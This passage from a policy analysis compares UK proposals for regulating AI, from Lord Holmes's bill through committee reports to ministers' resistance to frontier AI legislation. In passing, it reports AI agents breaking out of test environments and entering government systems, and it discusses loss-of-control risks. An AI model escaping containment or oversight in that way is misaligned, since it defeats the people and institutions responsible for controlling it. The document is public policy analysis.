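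Parliament also cannot tell from polls which kind of law to pass. According to Hersey's *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute used its own polling on distrust of AI to argue for better-funded regulators and against an all-encompassing bill. The campaign group ControlAI wants controls on the most powerful systems, and in the YouGov poll it published in *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 74% supported making the government's AI safety institute a regulator.

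Lord Holmes cited the poll's 89% figure in his February briefing as support for his AI Authority, but left out the words about enforcement. His Authority would have no enforcement powers of its own, so the poll is better evidence for a stronger regulator than for the one he proposed.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for such a regulator on 14 September 2026 in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. The inquiry therefore tested existing law more thoroughly than either Lords debate did, though a human rights committee naturally focuses more on harms than on the cost of preventing them.

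The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without good reason, and scan faces in public without consent. It concluded that many laws might apply to AI but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress.

According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), UK law mostly applies only after someone puts an AI system to use, and regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a dangerous one from reaching the market. Computer Weekly reported from one of the committee's hearings that Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the equality regulator all lack the power to approve or refuse new AI products. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee,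 compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. The comparison works well for a tool with one purpose, such as reading X-rays, but less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can test every use in advance.

The committee also thought the law fails to put responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent harm. It found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. An employer that buys a biased recruitment tool, for instance, may be liable for the result even though the developer was better placed to find the fault. The committee's bill would require developers, suppliers and users to check high-risk systems, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Parliament would still have to decide who is responsible when a company adapts another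 firm's model and the fault could lie with either.

The committee's recommendations are detailed enough to compare with Lord Holmes's bill, though the committee did not draft a bill itself. Some of the details below come from *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

| | Lord Holmes's bill | The committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | An Authority that reviews, coordinates and advises | An independent regulator that can punish companies and take systems off the market |
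| Before release | No approval needed | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Bans | None | Some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and very powerful systems that could escape human control |
| Main duties | An AI officer in every business that uses AI, and records of training data | Checks by developers, suppliers and users of high-risk systems |
| Telling people | Labels and warnings on any product involving AI | An explanation when AI could significantly affect people |

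The committee's regulator would be much more powerful than the one in Lord Holmes's bill, but the committee would impose its heaviest duties on fewer businesses. A shop that used AI for simple administrative tasks would face light requirements under the committee's plan, while Lord Holmes's bill would make it appoint an officer. The rejected job applicant would also do better under the committee's plan, because the employer would have to tell her that it had used AI and for what purpose, and she could complain to a single regulator.

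The committee differs most from Lord Holmes in recommending a ban on very powerful systems, since his bill concentrates on everyday uses. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had recently introduced a private member's bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. But the recommendation was not his alone. Ten members attended the meeting that agreed the report, with the crossbench peer Lord Alton in the chair.

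The government had two months to respond, until 14 November 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". This could mean that ministers replied without promising anything or that they did not reply at all. Privacy International and other organisations have since written to the prime minister and the AI minister to complain that the government has still not regulated AI in a way that protects human rights.

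## The case for existing regulators or a narrower law

Opponents of Lord Holmes's bill disagree about what the UK should do instead. Some would leave AI to existing regulators and give them more money and staff. Others want a new law that covers only the few companies that build frontier AI, which his bill barely touches. The Conservative government relied on existing regulators in 2024. Labour promised the narrower law, but more than two years after taking office it had not introduced one.

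### Waiting until the risks are clearer

Viscount Camrose told peers in March 2024 that existing regulators could act on AI straight away, while a new system would take time to design. According to Hansard, the government had announced more than £100 million for AI research and regulation, including £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. It was also reviewing whether regulators had the powers they needed.

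He said every country would have to legislate once it better understood the risks of the most capable systems, and that their developers might need binding rules. But a law passed too soon could miss the real dangers, burden harmless uses or quickly go out of date. At third reading in May, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, he said he would rather wait for a law aimed at specific risks than pass "blanket legislation".

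It is hard to know when to stop waiting, and Camrose gave no test for that. Rough (2026) reported in *AI safety*, an October 2026 House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that there was still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If ministers wait for that disagreement to end, they may never legislate. The case for waiting is also much weaker for familiar harms such as biased recruitment than for the dangers of future models.

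The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee broadly agreed with Camrose. In its last report before the 2024 election, summarised in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it said the sector-by-sector approach was right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that approach proved insufficient.

Supporters of the bill doubted that existing regulators could regulate AI well. Lord Thomas said the government's "fundamental flaw" was leaving the current system in place. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, said few people had the necessary expertise, and that a regulator with too much else on its agenda would produce something "dilute and feeble". The shortage is real, but a new Authority would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and might take specialists from Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's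 Office.

Iqbal Mohamed MP raised a different problem in a Commons debate in December 2025 (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said regulators can audit a service that people provide, but have no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides it. Parliament could fix this without an AI Authority by giving each regulator the power to inspect AI systems. This would require a law, so money and staff alone would not be enough.

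### Large firms, self-regulation and investment

Baroness Stowell, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said in the March debate that she disagreed with the idea of an AI authority. She feared that extensive rules would protect the companies that already dominate technology. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over its sales, while a start-up may have to pay for them before it has sold anything. She also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

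Her concern applies strongly to the bill's requirement for AI officers, but much less to its advisory Authority. She did support some new rules. She wanted safety tests for the riskiest models, as long as the tests did not keep newcomers out of the market, and she wanted ministers to update copyright law.

Lord Fairfax also worried about capture, but thought it could happen without a regulator. He reported a suspicion "in some quarters" that the prime minister had already succumbed to it. Some people also thought ministers were reluctant to upset the leading companies while the AI Safety Institute was gaining access to their models. Two years later, Labour ministers openly cited this access as a reason not to legislate.

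Lord Vaizey, another Conservative, had strongly supported the Online Safety Act but did not think it was time for an AI safety regulator. He said the internet's technical standards had long depended on self-regulation, and AI could largely do the same. He also complained that the UK already had a confusing number of AI bodies.

The internet is not a close comparison, because companies all gain from agreeing on how computers exchange data, whereas a developer that skips a safety test may gain an advantage over one that does not. The Bishop of Worcester told peers that large technology companies had repeatedly put profit before their users' safety. He wanted the white paper's principles to have legal force, with fines for companies that deliberately ignored them.

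Lord Vaizey also said that the text of the Online Safety Act mattered less than the staff and expertise Ofcom now had. This is a good argument for building up existing regulators, but it also supports Lord Holmes's case, because Ofcom needed many of those people to carry out duties the Act gave it.

Baroness Moyo supported the bill but feared that a law focused on risk would put investors off. She cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $4.4 trillion a year to company profits. She thought regulators should also be responsible for keeping markets competitive.

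Lord Holmes replied that heavy-handed rules would be a failure of regulation and that "right-size" rules attract investment. This is hard to dispute, because a rule that drove investors away would not be the right size, but it does not show what his bill would cost an investor.

### Labour's promise of a narrower law

A law limited to frontier AI would avoid several of these objections. It would apply only to a handful of very large companies, so small businesses would have no duties under it. It would also address dangers that are not specific to one sector. For instance, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether a bank or a hospital has bought it.

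However, a law limited to frontier AI would do little about everyday harms. The tool that rejects a job applicant may be a simple program, not frontier AI, and even if it runs on a frontier model, the fault may lie in how the employer uses it.

In 2024, Labour's front bench was confident about legislating. Speaking for the party in March, Baroness Twycross asked why ministers were "procrastinating" and said, "A Labour Government would act decisively and not delay." She said Labour would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI. She welcomed the principles behind Lord Holmes's bill but did not endorse his solution.

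In May, Lord Leong told peers that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". He warned that the most powerful models could help terrorists build weapons if nobody checked them. He also wished the bill well in the Commons, although it was quite unlike the law Labour intended to pass. Labour's policy on frontier AI was closer to that of Camrose, who had already accepted that developers of the most capable models might need binding rules, and who differed from Labour mainly on when to act.

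The party's manifesto in June promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July did not include an AI bill. It said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models.

The promised consultation did not follow quickly either. When Lord Holmes asked about it on 17 November 2025, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said she could not confirm when a bill would come because the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions. She offered only to keep Parliament updated on the timing of any consultations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Lord Holmes said the last government's policy had largely been "wait and see" and that Labour's was the same. His comparison was fair on timing, since Labour had criticised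 the Conservatives for this kind of delay.

Peers were still asking for a date in June 2026. According to Hansard, one told the Lords that the government was bringing in cybersecurity law across many sectors but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety. The same peer thought the UK feared harming growth and the United States feared falling behind China.

### Burnham's government and the cyber bill

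By the autumn of 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attended cabinet. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the previous week and saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

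Narayan set out the policy more fully in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone. He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills and factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state appointed four factory inspectors. Narayan concluded from this history that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

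The example of the factory inspectors partly weakens Narayan's argument, because they had an Act of Parliament to enforce. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no power to compel developers, so Narayan could only urge companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot control.

The government's one specific legislative plan that day was for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from cyberattack. Ministers would "explore strengthening" parts of the bill and the wider rules around it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They wanted to cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, and to look at how companies might report near misses as well as serious incidents. The announcement included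 no draft clause, and ministers had yet to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

Adding AI rules to an existing bill would be quicker than starting a new one, and reports of near misses could warn the government of a problem before it caused serious harm. But a bill focused on hospitals and utilities might require a hospital to report that an AI agent had disrupted its systems without requiring the developer to report that the same agent had escaped during testing months earlier. To cover the developer, ministers would have to extend the bill well beyond organisations like hospitals and utilities.

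Byrne's committee said it would test the proposals against the evidence in its new inquiry. The inquiry had opened on 13 October with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

### *Guardrails for growth*

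The committee published its first report from the inquiry on 18 November. It has 11 members: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety:

- no agreed definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no legal power to obtain access to models
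- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over how companies train, contain and use models before release
- no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

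Lord Holmes's bill would help with very few of these, mainly through its accredited auditors. Parliament would have to pass a stronger Act to give a public body the power to make developers provide access to their models or to halt a release.

The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident. If the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, no one is required to act. This last point is perhaps the strongest argument for a law, because voluntary cooperation is most likely to fail when a company has the most to lose by delaying a release.

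The committee thought rules for frontier AI would not be enough by themselves, so it also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Its plan is broader than the law Labour promised in 2024, because the digital rights would address some of the everyday harms that concern Lord Holmes. The committee did not say that a single Act should do all this, and asked ministers to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

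Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the committee calculated in its report that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems. Neither the £400 billion figure nor the PwC estimate that Lord Holmes quoted measures the effect of regulation.

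### Access to new models

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counterproductive (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He was concerned that the UK might pass a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

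Reynolds was answering calls from senior figures as well as campaigners. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had said a few days earlier that testing before release should become normal. On 30 November Burnham had urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A minister can consistently support an international rule and oppose a national one, but the UK would then have no binding rule until other governments agreed.

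There are two separate concerns about access. Developers might stop selling their newest models in the UK, leaving British businesses and hospitals behind, or they might stop showing models to the AI Security Institute before release. Constantin noted that officials fear a new regulator could lead to the second. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

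Whether a developer would leave the British market would depend on what the law required and how much the market was worth to it. A company that already writes a safety report for another government could send the UK a copy at little cost, but a rule that let a British regulator delay a worldwide launch would be far more expensive. Developers sell models in the European Union despite its AI Act, which suggests they will accept considerable regulation to reach customers, but the EU is a much larger market than the UK. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory approval before release than against incident reporting or protection for whistleblowers.

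The risk to the Institute's early access is harder to dismiss. The Institute learns a lot from working with developers, and recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. Companies might share less with it if they thought a regulator would use the results against them. Parliament could keep the Institute separate from the regulator, but the regulator would then need its own experts or some of the Institute's findings.

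Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. It could, for example, require developers to let the Institute test a model before they sell it in the UK. A company that refused would have to give up its British customers, whereas under the present arrangement it can refuse and keep them. But if it gave them up, the UK would lose both the product and the chance to examine it.

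Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complicate both arguments. A developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, so they would not lose access to it under a UK law, but a UK regulator could not easily control it either. Byrne's committee warned that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, and accepted that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A British safety law would therefore probably most affect the American companies that already work with the Institute.

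This is a good reason to seek an international agreement, which both the government and the committee want. Ministers plan to make AI a central subject of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could use the presidency to secure a global convention. But the committee wants ministers to strengthen UK law in the meantime, while Reynolds says this is not something one country can do alone.
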